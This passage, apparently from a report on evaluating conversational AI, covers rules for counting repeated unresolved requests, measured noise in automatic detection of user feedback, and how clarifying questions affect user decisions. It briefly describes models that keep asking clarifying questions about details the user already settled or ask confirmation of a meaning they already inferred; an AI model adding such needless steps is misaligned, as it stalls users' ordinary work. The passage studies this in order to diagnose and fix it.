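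Counting repeated requests also needs clear rules. *SCOPE* (2026) gives rules for identifying requests that a user has raised at least three times without getting them resolved. Rewording the request counts as raising it again, and so does answering a clarifying question by only restating the request. A message that changes what the user fundamentally needs doesn't count. The reviewer also has to count the messages instead of relying on the user's claim to have asked three times.

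Dutta and colleagues describe two habits that cause repeated clarifying questions. In one, the model keeps drawing finer distinctions within a detail the user has already settled. In the other, it infers the right meaning but still asks the user to confirm it. The fix in both cases is to answer the user's original question.

Automatic counts of user feedback are noisy. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations for whether it contained feedback on the previous reply. GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Current models will probably do better, but a developer should still check a sample by hand. Feedback is also common in long conversations about any topic, so it is more useful to compare branched replies with other replies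 to similar questions.

A user who follows the wrong branch and leaves satisfied produces none of these signs. Fewer follow-ups can also accompany worse decisions. Zheng and colleagues' participants asked for changes to 54% of replies without clarifying questions and 40% with them, but they also accepted more of the faulty replies when clarifying questions came first. To find these errors, a developer can randomly vary the kind of reply in the live product and later ask a sample of users what they needed and what they did.
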